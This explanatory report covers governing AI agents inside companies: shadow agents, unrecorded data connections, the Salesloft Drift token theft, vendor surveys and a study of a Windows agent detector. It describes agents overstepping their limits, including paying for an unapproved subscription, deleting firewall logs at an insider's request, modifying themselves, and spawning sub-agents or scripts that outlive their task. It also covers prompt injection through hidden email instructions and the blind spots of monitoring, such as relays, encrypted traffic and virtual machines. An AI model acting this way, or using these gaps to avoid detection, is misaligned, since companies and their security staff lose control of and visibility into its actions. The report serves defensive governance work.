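# AI agents already running inside companies: unrecorded data connections, self-modification and how to govern them

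## What enterprise agents are and what governing them involves

An AI agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out. Companies use agents to write and test code, handle support tickets, process invoices and search internal records, often without a person approving each step. An agent can read a customer database, send an email or change a setting, using access that belongs to an employee or the company. Governing agents means knowing which ones exist, limiting what they can do, checking what they have changed and being able to stop them. This is difficult because surveys suggest that many agents run without the knowledge of the people responsible for security, and some agents can alter their own instructions, memory or tools after a company has approved them.

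### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from ordinary software

Canale and Soulis (2026) write in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how to detect unapproved agents on company laptops, that "a chatbot answers; an agent acts." A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Ordinary business software also acts, but it follows steps its developers set in advance.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security from a company that sells agents, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle an invoice. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor's record, and asks someone if a detail looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules, and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related emails, chooses which tools to use, and adapts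 when information is missing.

An employee, conventional software and an agent would all process a routine invoice with the same result. Their responses differ when the invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to a manager. Conventional software would stop because it has no rule for renewals. The agent may infer that invoice processing depends on the subscription and try to pay for it. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, the payment will pass every technical check, even though nobody at the company decided to sign a new contract. Much of the trouble with agents arises because the access a company gives them for one purpose also works for others.

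### One invoice through the loop

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice to a company whose finance team runs an agent.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a text. It contains the company's standing instructions, the task, the email with its invoice, and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model processes this text and produces an output that names a tool and its inputs, for example a request to look up purchase order 7731.
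3. The harness extracts the request and passes it to the tool, a function that queries the purchasing database.
4. The database returns the order. The harness adds it to the text and runs the model again.
5. The model proposes the next action, perhaps checking the bank details against the vendor's record, perhaps submitting the payment. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool request, or until the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

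The model only produces text, and every effect on the company's systems passes through the harness, a tool and whatever access that tool has. A company can therefore put a check at any of those points without predicting what the model will produce. The harness alone is a poor safeguard because, as OpenAI points out, it does not by itself isolate an agent from the machine it runs on; that depends on the surrounding environment.

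Tools may come with the harness or from elsewhere, such as an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A finance team might install one so that its agent can search the accounting system. On a laptop, the server runs with the permissions of the user's account. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change something, rather than look something up, grew from 27% to 65% of usage.

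The tool needs a credential to query the purchasing database. A credential is data that proves to a system that a request comes from an account with access, such as an API key that a developer pastes into the agent's settings. An OAuth grant is a permission that lets one application use an account in another without its password. An employee who clicks "Allow" to let the agent read the invoices mailbox creates a grant, which may keep working long after the employee has forgotten about it.

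Persistent state is anything an agent keeps that can affect later tasks, such as memories, settings and skills (stored procedures or code that the agent can reuse). For example, an agent that saves the note "this supplier's invoices need no purchase order" in March may act on it in April, even if the note is false.

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The weakness is in the first step of the loop. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, describes how the agent combines its standing instructions, the user's request,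 its memory and outside information into a single prompt. The model then has to separate commands from other content, and sometimes it fails. If the injected text reaches the agent's memory, the attack can affect later tasks.

How much software counts as an agent depends on the definition. The Australian Signals Directorate describes agentic systems as pursuing loosely specified objectives, acting autonomously and making long-term plans. Canale and Soulis count software as an agent if it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its environment. Their test is more useful to a company listing its agents, because a technician can check each part. It also covers software that few people would call an AI system, such as a script of a few dozen lines that an analyst wrote to tidy up a shared folder.

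### Where an agent runs and who can observe it

An agent runs wherever its harness runs, which can be on an employee's device, on the company's servers or in a provider's cloud. The model usually runs somewhere else, so even an agent on a laptop typically sends its prompts, including the documents it has retrieved, to the model's provider.

On an employee's device, the agent can run shell commands, open files and drive a browser with the employee's own privileges. The employee can watch it work. The company owns the machine and could in principle observe a great deal, but each of its usual monitoring tools detects only part of this activity. According to Canale and Soulis, network monitoring shows an encrypted connection to some service, often through infrastructure that unrelated services share, but not which program opened it. It also misses laptops outside the corporate network and models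 that run entirely on the laptop. A software inventory lists installed products, so it misses home-made scripts that have no installer. The remaining option is to examine the device's running processes and the configuration files in which many agents declare their MCP servers.

A company can monitor an agent best when the agent runs on the company's own servers. The company then manages the harness, the credentials and the access controls, so it can log each tool call and match it against the records of the system that received it. The model's provider still processes whatever the harness sends. Even with these logs, the company may not understand what the agent did. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs grow large and repetitive, and that tools may act outside what the agent's own monitoring covers. For example, if a tool starts a job on another server, what the job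 does is recorded on that server.

Monitoring a developer's laptop doesn't show what an agent does in a provider's cloud. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for instance, edits files and runs tests away from the developer's machine. Canale and Soulis exclude such agents from their detector's scope because the agents leave no trace on that machine. The company can still see requests arriving at its own systems, such as when the agent reads a code repository through an OAuth grant, but it depends on the provider's records for what happened between those requests. OpenAI advises companies to understand what evidence a provider can supply, and says the company remains responsible for deciding who may start an agent, which data it may use and when a person must approve an action.

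Many agents run across more than one of these places. A harness in a provider's cloud may call a connector, a small program that links it to a database inside the company's network. The company is still responsible for securing the connector, even though the request came from outside. A record that lists such an agent only as "in the cloud" would omit the connector, which is the part the company can most easily control.

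### How many companies use agents

In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations the share stayed flat at 22%. McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions against treating the results as a count of all firms. People who answer a consultancy's survey about AI probably tend to work at companies that use more of it than most.

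Official statistics use better samples but broader categories. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, uses a nationally representative survey to estimate that 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Firms that knowingly run agents can be only part of that 18%. But the same paper finds that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes where the firm had not formally adopted it. Company surveys can count only the agents that respondents know about, and the others matter at least as much for governance.

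### The governance gap

The governance gap is the difference between what a company's agents can do and what the company knows about, has authorised and can stop. The gap has no natural unit, but a company can find it by trying to answer four questions about each agent: is it in our records, what can it reach, what can it change (including itself), and who can stop it?

A shadow agent is one that runs without the knowledge or approval of those responsible for IT and security. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key missing from it. The comparison is easy to skip, but without it the registry lists only the agents whose owners registered them. OpenAI also recommends that each entry name an accountable owner, a business purpose, the systems and data the agent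 can reach, and the actions it can take.

An agent can usually reach more than its job description implies. OpenAI separates an agent's reachable surface (the data, systems, actions and destinations open to it) from its effective blast radius, which is the harm it could still do with all enforced controls in place. If an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, requiring a person to approve every reply shrinks the blast radius, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another route that needs no approval. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the company checked only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal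 because a trusted agent took every action.

The question of what an agent can change starts with the company's systems. In another of the agency's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. It helps to identify an agent's "maximum completed effect", OpenAI's term for the most consequential thing the agent can finish before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

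Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own model, instructions, memory, tools or workflow. It can make the answers to the other questions out of date. For example, an agent changes what it can reach when it installs a new MCP server, and makes the registry incomplete when it creates a second agent. The Australian Signals Directorate would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. This would rule out the most direct kind of change, but an agent could still change its behaviour considerably through its memory and skills without changing its privileges.

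OpenAI explains that stopping an agent takes two separate operations, ending its task and revoking its credentials. Ending the task may leave another service with a valid access token, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. In many companies, different people will control these operations, and if the agent runs in a provider's cloud, the provider may partly control one of them. The answer to "Who can stop it?" therefore has to name someone for each operation, and both people have to be reachable when the agent is running, which may be at night.

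Governing agents largely raises questions that any IT department should already ask about its software. The Australian Signals Directorate wants companies to handle agents within their existing security frameworks because it considers AI systems to be fundamentally IT systems. It also observes that rules designed for human actors do not always carry over to autonomous agents. A reviewer who knows the code and permissions of conventional software can say fairly well what it will do, but an agent's permissions show only what it could do, because the model determines its actions while it runs.

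The questions also suggest an order for the work. A company first needs to understand how agents come to reach data without anyone recording it, so that it knows where to look for the agents and their connections. Each agent it decides to keep needs its own identity, an owner and permissions limited to its task. With that baseline for comparison, the company can examine how the agent changes itself, review those changes and reverse the bad ones. Next, it can set up approval, monitoring and a way to stop agents while they run, and then check the whole arrangement against what governments and standards bodies ask for. Emergencies take priority over this order. For example, a company that discovers an agent with access to payments and no owner should cut off that access the same day.

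## How agents reach data without anyone recording it

A data connection is any route by which an agent reads from or writes to a system, inside or outside the company. Companies usually learn of these connections when developers write them into source code that colleagues review, or when purchasing departments sign contracts with the suppliers that will hold the data. An agent can acquire a connection without either happening. The developer then misses it because it isn't in anything they wrote, and the security team misses it because the traffic looks like an employee at work.

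### Access that the employee already has

An agent on a laptop shares the employee's privileges, which may cover shared drives, a browser already signed in to the sales system, and passwords that other programs saved months ago. Nobody lists these when installing the agent. If a developer once saved a database password in their home folder, a coding agent they install to fix failing tests has access to the database too, though they probably think of it as having access only to the code.

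The security team sees nothing unusual, because the employee is allowed to do these things. Okta, which sells identity management for agents, points out that an agent's activity looks like legitimate API traffic to network tools and like an authorised process to laptop monitoring tools. The agent's actions are logged under the employee's name, with nothing to distinguish them from the employee's own.

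OAuth grants extend this access to software outside the company. Okta gives the examples of employees connecting the code editor Cursor to GitHub, Claude to Google Workspace, or a meeting notetaker to their calendar. The employee clicks "Allow" but may not know how much the permission covers, and the security team may not know that the software's vendor exists.

Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications, traced an April 2026 intrusion to Context.ai, a small AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there into the employee's Vercel account, and eventually decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain keys and passwords. Context.ai's *Security Update* states that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its office product with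 a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed.

Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* describes this as a gap in how the company defined a vendor, rather than a gap in procurement. Nobody had bought anything, so a purchasing review had nothing to catch. Network monitoring would have helped little either, because a grant of this kind lets the tool's servers exchange data directly with Google's, and the traffic never crosses the employer's network.

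### Connections that arrive in files and updates

Coding agents use the MCP servers listed in their configuration files. Canale and Soulis list where common agents keep these files in the user's profile, and note that many agents also read a file inside the project folder. A developer who downloads a project may therefore also get the configuration for an MCP server that a colleague added a year ago, with access to a system the developer has never used. Someone could have reviewed that file, but a reviewer checking what an application connects to will read the application itself rather than a file that configures the developer's tools.

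A project folder can be anywhere on any laptop, so security teams have trouble finding the servers declared in it. Canale and Soulis's own detector reads only the files in the user's profile, so it misses servers declared per project. They cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of those servers were missing from the company's central inventory.

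Suppliers also add agents to software that a company already uses. A helpdesk product, for example, may gain an agent that is switched on by default and uses the product's existing access. The customer's developers have no part in this, and the administrator who manages the product may find out only from the release notes, if at all. The security team approved the product years ago and has no new connection to review. BRG's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026), a consultancy's short summary of an interview, names default-on features as one reason companies struggle to tell which agent acted and what data it accessed. There is little evidence on how often suppliers do this.

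A supplier can also start passing data to a subprocessor, another company that handles customers' data on the supplier's behalf. Salesloft, which sells sales software, announced on its security page, *Trust Center*, that Ada Chatbot would become a subprocessor in March 2026 and 1Mind in May. Such notices are routine, and a customer who doesn't read them will list Salesloft in its inventory but not the new subprocessors.

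A connector that could only read support tickets may also be able to close them and issue refunds after an update. When the harness connects to an MCP server, it retrieves the list of available tools and passes it to the model, so the agent can use a new action straight away. Many configuration files start the server with a command that can download the package again, so two laptops with identical files may run different versions. The developer sees no code change, and the security team sees the same server name as before. If the original grant allowed writing as well as reading, nobody has to consent again. Help Net Security's *How AI agents are turning security inside-out* argues that agents gain capabilities without redeployment and that data flows change without code changes, but gives no examples.

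### Connections that come about while the agent runs

Many agents have a few very general tools, such as a shell tool that can run any command or a web tool that can fetch any address. The source code contains only an instruction to run whatever command the model produces, so the destination first appears when the model writes it.

Suppose a developer builds an agent that summarises error reports. One report mentions a file in cloud storage, and the agent downloads it with a program that was already on the machine. The developer could read every line of the agent's code and find no mention of the storage service. Testing might also miss the connection because, as Help Net Security points out, agents with identical configurations can do very different things when their inputs differ.

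The security team might catch the download by recording every process on the machine. But Canale and Soulis note that some tools, including file edits and web requests, run inside the agent's own process and start no separate program. The monitoring software records one program making a web request, which nearly every program on a laptop does.

An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, or write a script that calls a model and schedule it to run every night. The developer who set up the original agent may never know the new one exists. If the new agent uses the same credentials, the security team sees a single account with a lot of activity. The nightly script may keep running under the employee's name long after the original task is finished.

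Canale and Soulis offer a simple model of how such leftovers accumulate. Let X(t) be the number of unapproved scripts, automations and MCP servers in month t, and A(t) the number of employees who use unapproved agents. Each of these employees creates ρ new items a month. A fraction φ of the existing items are themselves agentic and create σ more each, while the company retires or abandons a share δ of the total. Then

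X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

The number of unapproved items eventually levels off if they reproduce more slowly than they are retired (σφ < δ). If they reproduce faster than they are retired (σφ > δ), the number grows exponentially, even if no more employees adopt agents. In one illustration, each user creates half an item a month and existing items reproduce at 10% a month. If the company retires 15% of items each month, it ends up with ten unapproved items per employee. If it retires only 5%, the number grows without limit.

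These numbers are made up to show how the model behaves. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and a real company would have limited budgets and attention, so it is unclear whether any company is above the threshold. The model does give a reason to care about scripts that outlive their task, since a company can't deliberately retire a script it hasn't found.

### Where the prompts go

An agent's prompts include whatever it has retrieved, so its link to the model is also a data connection, and often the one that carries the most data.

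This route may include companies that nobody considered. Canale and Soulis describe aggregators such as OpenRouter, which resell hundreds of models through a single interface, and relays, which expose a provider's API under an arbitrary domain name. Most agents can switch between them by changing one environment variable. A developer who inherits that variable from a colleague's setup script might still believe that the agent connects directly to the model's maker when another company is handling every prompt.

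The security team may keep a list of well-known providers' addresses, but a relay's address won't be on it. Even a listed provider can be hard to recognise, because its encrypted traffic often passes through a content-delivery network that unrelated services share. A newer technique called Encrypted Client Hello also hides the server's name.

If the model runs on the developer's laptop, through a program such as Ollama, there is no traffic to a model provider for the security team to find. The agent's tools can still query the customer database and email the results to someone, though the developer may assume that everything about a "local" agent stays local.

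When agents share an API key, the system that receives their requests logs them all under one name. If one of five agents deletes a record, nobody can tell from that log which one did it, and revoking the key stops all five. Pasting in the team's existing key is the quickest way for a developer to get an agent working, but a separate credential for each agent would avoid both problems. Claw Times reports that 45.6% of teams use shared keys for agents, but it took the figure from VentureBeat's account of a survey by the vendor Gravitee, so it is only a rough indication.

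### A constructed example: one bug and seven logs

The following example is invented, though it uses the kind of project file that Canale and Soulis describe.

1. A developer at an online shop downloads the code repository for the returns service, opens it in a coding agent and asks why some customers receive two refunds.
2. The harness finds a project file that declares an MCP server named "support-db". A colleague added it nine months ago. The harness asks whether to trust the project's servers, and the developer clicks yes.
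3. The harness starts the server as a program on the laptop. The server logs in to the customer-support database with an account that the whole team shares.
4. The model requests a search for customers with two refunds. The server returns 340 records, with names, email addresses and home addresses.
5. The harness adds the records to the text and sends it to the model's provider. The model finds the bug, and the developer fixes it.

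The developer is satisfied, but 340 customers' details have gone to another company. The returns service's source code contains no reference to the support database or the model's provider.

| Log | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Repository access log | The developer's download of the code | The server that the harness started from it |
| Software inventory | The coding agent, if it has an installer | The MCP server |
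| Process monitoring on the laptop | The agent starting a second program | The search and its results |
| Network log | Encrypted connections from the laptop to the database and to a shared delivery network | The program behind each connection and the data it carried |
| Database audit log, if switched on | The search, the time, the shared account and the laptop's address | The agent's involvement and where the records went next |
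| Model provider's usage log | The API key, the time and the amount of text | The database that the text came from |
| Harness's session record | The developer's question, the tool request and the records returned | Anything the MCP server did beyond answering the request |

Only the harness's session record connects the question, the search and the customers' details. In this example, that record is a file on the developer's laptop. The security team doesn't collect it, and the developer can delete it.

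Without that file, an investigator would have to match the other logs by time. The database log shows a search from this laptop at 14:02:11, and the network log shows a large encrypted upload two seconds later. The timing suggests a connection, but the logs would look much the same if the developer had run the search by hand and then uploaded some holiday photos. Tracing the search would be even harder if the MCP server ran on a machine that the whole team used, because the database log would show the same address for everyone.

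### The Salesloft Drift token theft

In August 2025 an attacker stole data from hundreds of companies through connections the companies had set up themselves. They had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites, to other systems, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. The attacker stole the OAuth tokens, the credentials that make these connections work, and used them to take the data. The attacker directed the theft, not an AI agent, but it went through connections that customers trusted and few of them watched.

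According to Salesloft, the attacker had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted at the time that Salesloft had not said how the attacker got into the GitHub account. Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August and reports no flaw in Salesforce itself. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

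Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed account by a victim. The attacker used the Drift integration's credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August. Over the next few days, the attacker listed the types of record, counted them, and checked how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs, but began investigating only after Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August.

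The logs did contain a clue in the IP addresses the attacker used. Salesloft later explained that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, so any successful login with a Drift token from elsewhere is suspect. Both addresses from which the attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system are on Salesloft's list of malicious ones. A rule that checked logins against Drift's addresses could have raised an alarm on 12 August, but Cloudflare would have needed the address list in advance and someone who thought a chatbot's logins were worth checking. Cloudflare also notes that logs of traffic between two outside services can be difficult to capture.

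Customers were also slow to learn what had happened. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's alert didn't mention the theft. Salesloft at first believed that only customers with a Salesforce connection were exposed. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated because it knew it used Drift, and it found one exposed email account.

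A company's exposure depended on what it had connected to Drift. The security firm Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never linked it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Cloudflare had linked the two, and it found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support cases and replaced them. Some customers had pasted credentials into support cases, though Cloudflare had never asked them to. An inventory that recorded only the chatbot's access to support cases would not have shown that the cases contained credentials.

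### How common unknown agents are

Most of the figures come from surveys that security vendors paid for. The most prominent is *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, published in April 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In it, 82% of respondents had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, while 68% expressed high confidence in their visibility. If everyone answered both questions, at least half had discovered an unknown agent and were also highly confident. Of all respondents, 65% reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year.

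The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire; the Alliance's analysts handled the results. A sign-up form for a Cloud Security Alliance survey on the same topics, *The Age of Autonomous Action*, is very probably the form for this survey. It invited volunteers to answer about 29 questions in five minutes for a chance to win a gift card or headphones. Respondents would have had roughly ten seconds per question, which is little time to estimate how many agents their company has failed to notice.

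In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the 82% are those who had found at least one "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT had not known about. "Workflow" may include a good deal of ordinary automation. The association's press release carried a headline saying that enterprises "have" unknown agents, although an agent that a company discovered last year is no longer unknown. Companies also find agents only if they look for them, so a company with good visibility might discover more than one that never checks. The 68% and the 82% therefore contradict each other less than the press release suggests. It is more worrying that 41% had made such discoveries several times.

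Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and in language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Purchased online software with built-in automation and workflows created by developers were each named by 40%.

Other surveys asked different questions. Pathlock's *Enterprises Are Handing AI Agents Financial Workflows* (2026) surveyed 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers in May and found that 51% were not confident that they knew all the agents in their systems. Pathlock sells access controls for business software. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* asked heads of security to rate statements such as "I know where my agents are", and fewer than half felt confident that they could identify all their agents. In research by the vendor MIND, reported in Security Boulevard's *AI Agents*, nearly a third knew that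 they had unknown agents. It makes no sense to average the percentages, because having found an agent last year, doubting that the list is complete and knowing of a gap today are different things.

Reported incident rates vary even more. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes a survey that the agent-security vendor Zenity funded and helped design. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* covers a study conducted with Osterman Research.

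| Survey | Responses | What it counted | Share reporting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathlock | 286 | An AI incident that required investigation and remediation | 23% (31% unsure) |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 | A security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 | An agent-related incident, past year | 65% |
| IDM, on the Osterman study | 750 | A breach involving agents, past year | 88.4% |

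The results range from 23% to 88%, which is too wide for these surveys to be measuring the same thing. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed similar kinds of people only a few months apart and got 47% and then 65%. Incidents may have become more common, or the second survey may have used a looser definition or drawn different volunteers. Every respondent with an incident in the Token Security survey reported material harm to the business, which is odd because one would expect a few incidents to cause none.

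Leaders' confidence that they control AI access to data is a poor guide to whether they do. In a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the vendor Cequence, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure this, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). In the Osterman study, 72% of those who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised AI-related access to data had experienced such access within the year.

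The surveys' sponsors sell remedies for the problem they asked about, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more likely to answer. The results may still be right, and many security teams plausibly lack a complete list of agents. But the surveys can't establish what share of all companies has unknown agents, or whether those agents caused the incidents. They also don't compare agents with the ordinary software that would otherwise have done the work.

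Inspecting machines would give better evidence than asking people. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's finding that security programmes detect roughly a third of their organisation's real AI footprint, but the figure comes from customers of the vendor's discovery product, who presumably bought it because they suspected they were missing something.

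## Finding agents and their connections

No single log covers every agent, so a company has to search in several places. It can start with records that an administrator can read centrally and move on to sources that take more effort, in this order: OAuth grants and service accounts, network and proxy logs, employees' devices, and code and configuration files. It can then compare telemetry (automatically collected records of what software did while running) with its register of agents, and finally ask staff.

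### OAuth grants and service accounts

An agent needs access to read company data, and that access often leaves a record. NHIMG, which runs training on the credentials that software uses, recommends tracing an agent's authority to its source, such as an OAuth consent, an API key or a service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person).

Google's *OAuth log events* describes one such record, the log Google Workspace keeps when employees authorise outside applications to read their contacts, calendar or Drive files. An administrator can use it to look up which employees use which applications. The log covers grants like the one a Vercel employee gave to Context.ai. Checking it requires no software on anyone's laptop, and it can reveal agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud.

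The log of access grants doesn't show whether a model decides how an application uses its access. A calendar assistant that an employee connected years ago may since have become an agent under the same name and grant. The log also misses agents that need no grant because they use a signed-in browser or a saved database password. Recent logins show that a service account is still in use, but not how many agents share it.

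Employees can also build agents inside platforms the company has already approved. BetterCloud's *AI Agents Are the New Shadow IT and They're Harder to See* points out that nobody reviews such an agent, because the company's trust in the platform extends to it. An administrator has to look for these agents in each platform's console or use a product that lists agents from several platforms together. Microsoft says its Defender security software can find agents on platforms including Copilot Studio, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

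### Network and proxy logs

A proxy is a server that a company's web traffic passes through, and its logs show which outside services the company's machines contact. Security products match these logs against a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis give the example of Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, whose catalogue has more than 31,000 applications and includes categories for model providers and MCP servers. Defender can't find an application that isn't in the catalogue.

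These logs are a good way to find machines that contact well-known model providers, including servers nobody thought to inspect. They don't cover local models or off-network laptops, and they don't show whether a call to OpenAI came from an approved application or an unapproved script.

Encrypted traffic reveals more than its destination. Canale and Soulis cite AgentPrint, a research system that identifies which agent produced a sample of traffic. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.866 out of 1. To identify agents this way, a company would have to capture its traffic and train a classifier on each agent. Similar techniques can also infer the topic of a conversation, which an employer doesn't need to know to keep a list of agents.

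### Devices

Software on the laptop can link an agent to a program and a user. Microsoft is previewing a feature of Defender for Endpoint that lists supported agents, such as Cursor, Claude Desktop and OpenClaw, and the MCP servers configured on enrolled devices. Miller (2026), an independent analyst, notes in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that the feature requires a Plan 2 licence and protects only a narrow range of agents from abuse. Microsoft (2026) also shows a query that traces which critical resources a local agent can reach, which would help a security team decide which agents to deal with first.

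A list of products won't include a script that an analyst wrote last week. Canale and Soulis compared the traces that two agents left on the same Windows machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left six kinds of evidence, including an installed extension, configuration folders and a project history. A short home-made Python agent left two kinds, a connection to a model provider and a shell in which it ran commands. Anyone looking for home-made agents like this one has to identify them by what they do while they run.

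### The behavioural twin argument

Security software has long caught unknown malware by its behaviour, for example when a document editor starts a shell. Agents may be harder to identify this way because ordinary developer tools behave much like them. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages. The command `npm install`, which adds a JavaScript package to a project, downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run the package's installation scripts in a shell.

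Canale and Soulis put the difficulty in symbols. For a running program p, let β(p) be its behaviour, meaning the processes it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Let ι(p) be its identity, meaning the names and addresses attached to it, such as its product name, its publisher and the service it contacts. The evidence a program leaves is the pair

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Two programs a and b are *behavioural twins* if β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Now take any detector f that uses only behaviour. Because a and b behave identically, it has to give them the same verdict:

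f(a) = f(b)

If two programs look the same to a detector but only one is an agent, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program. Such a pair is easy to make by copying a script that polls a model and runs shell commands, then pointing the copy at Python's package index instead.

The result follows directly from the definitions, and Canale and Soulis call it trivial. It matters in practice only if real software comes close to being a twin, as `npm install` does. They also note that the argument doesn't rule out a better detector that uses timing, which counts as behaviour. A model sends its answer in small pieces as it generates them, which gives the traffic a distinctive rhythm, and an agent's next command may closely follow the end of an answer.

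The address helps only if the detector recognises it. If an agent reaches its model through an obscure relay and a harmless script contacts an obscure server, a detector that recognises neither address can't tell the two programs apart by address.

### How well the detector worked

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that uses both behaviour and identity to find agents. Its main rule for home-made agents flags any program that contacts a known model service and has started a shell or interpreter. Agent Detector recognises model services from a catalogue of 184 entries and has signatures for 39 known tools.

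They tested it on 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. They ran the whole set five times on one workstation with an ordinary user's rights. Most of the synthetic agents contacted a real model provider every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell. No model was involved, so the test reproduced the traces an agent leaves but not the work it does. The components were AI software that isn't an agent by itself, such as an MCP server running alone. The harmless workloads included three behavioural twins and five common developer tasks.

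The comparison included three simpler detectors. The first looked for the file names of known tools. The second, the interpreter rule, flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendant processes. The third, the any-process rule, applied the same test to all programs. A detection counts in the table if it occurred in most of the five runs.

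| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. On the same workstation, the any-process rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and Windows Explorer, the program that draws the Windows desktop. A security team using this rule would get an alert about nearly every developer.

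Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, partly because Canale and Soulis changed its rules after seeing the test. An early version wrongly flagged a harmless workload that had inherited a setting containing a model service's address. The next version missed all four agents whose providers use shared delivery networks. Canale and Soulis first blamed a lack of administrator rights, but the detector still missed those agents when run with them. The cause was how Windows stores the results of address lookups. They fixed both problems and acknowledge that these five cases are no longer a fair test, which leaves eight agents and eight harmless workloads.

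Agent Detector also found two of the 12 agents in only three out of five runs. One contacted OpenAI, and the detector missed it when Windows had discarded the record of the address lookup. The other called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, the detector found the OpenAI agent every time but never found the intermittent one, for a total of 11 out of 12. The difference came from the timing of the scans rather than the rights. In a separate experiment, the detector reported the intermittent agent in 15 of 40 scans run at random intervals.

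The detector missed three further agents, which aren't among the 12. One used a relay whose address was written into its code and wasn't in the catalogue. Another ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. The third ran inside WSL 2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine, where the detector can't see processes or connections. Both behavioural rules did catch the agent that used the relay, so a crude rule may still be useful for producing a list for a person to check.

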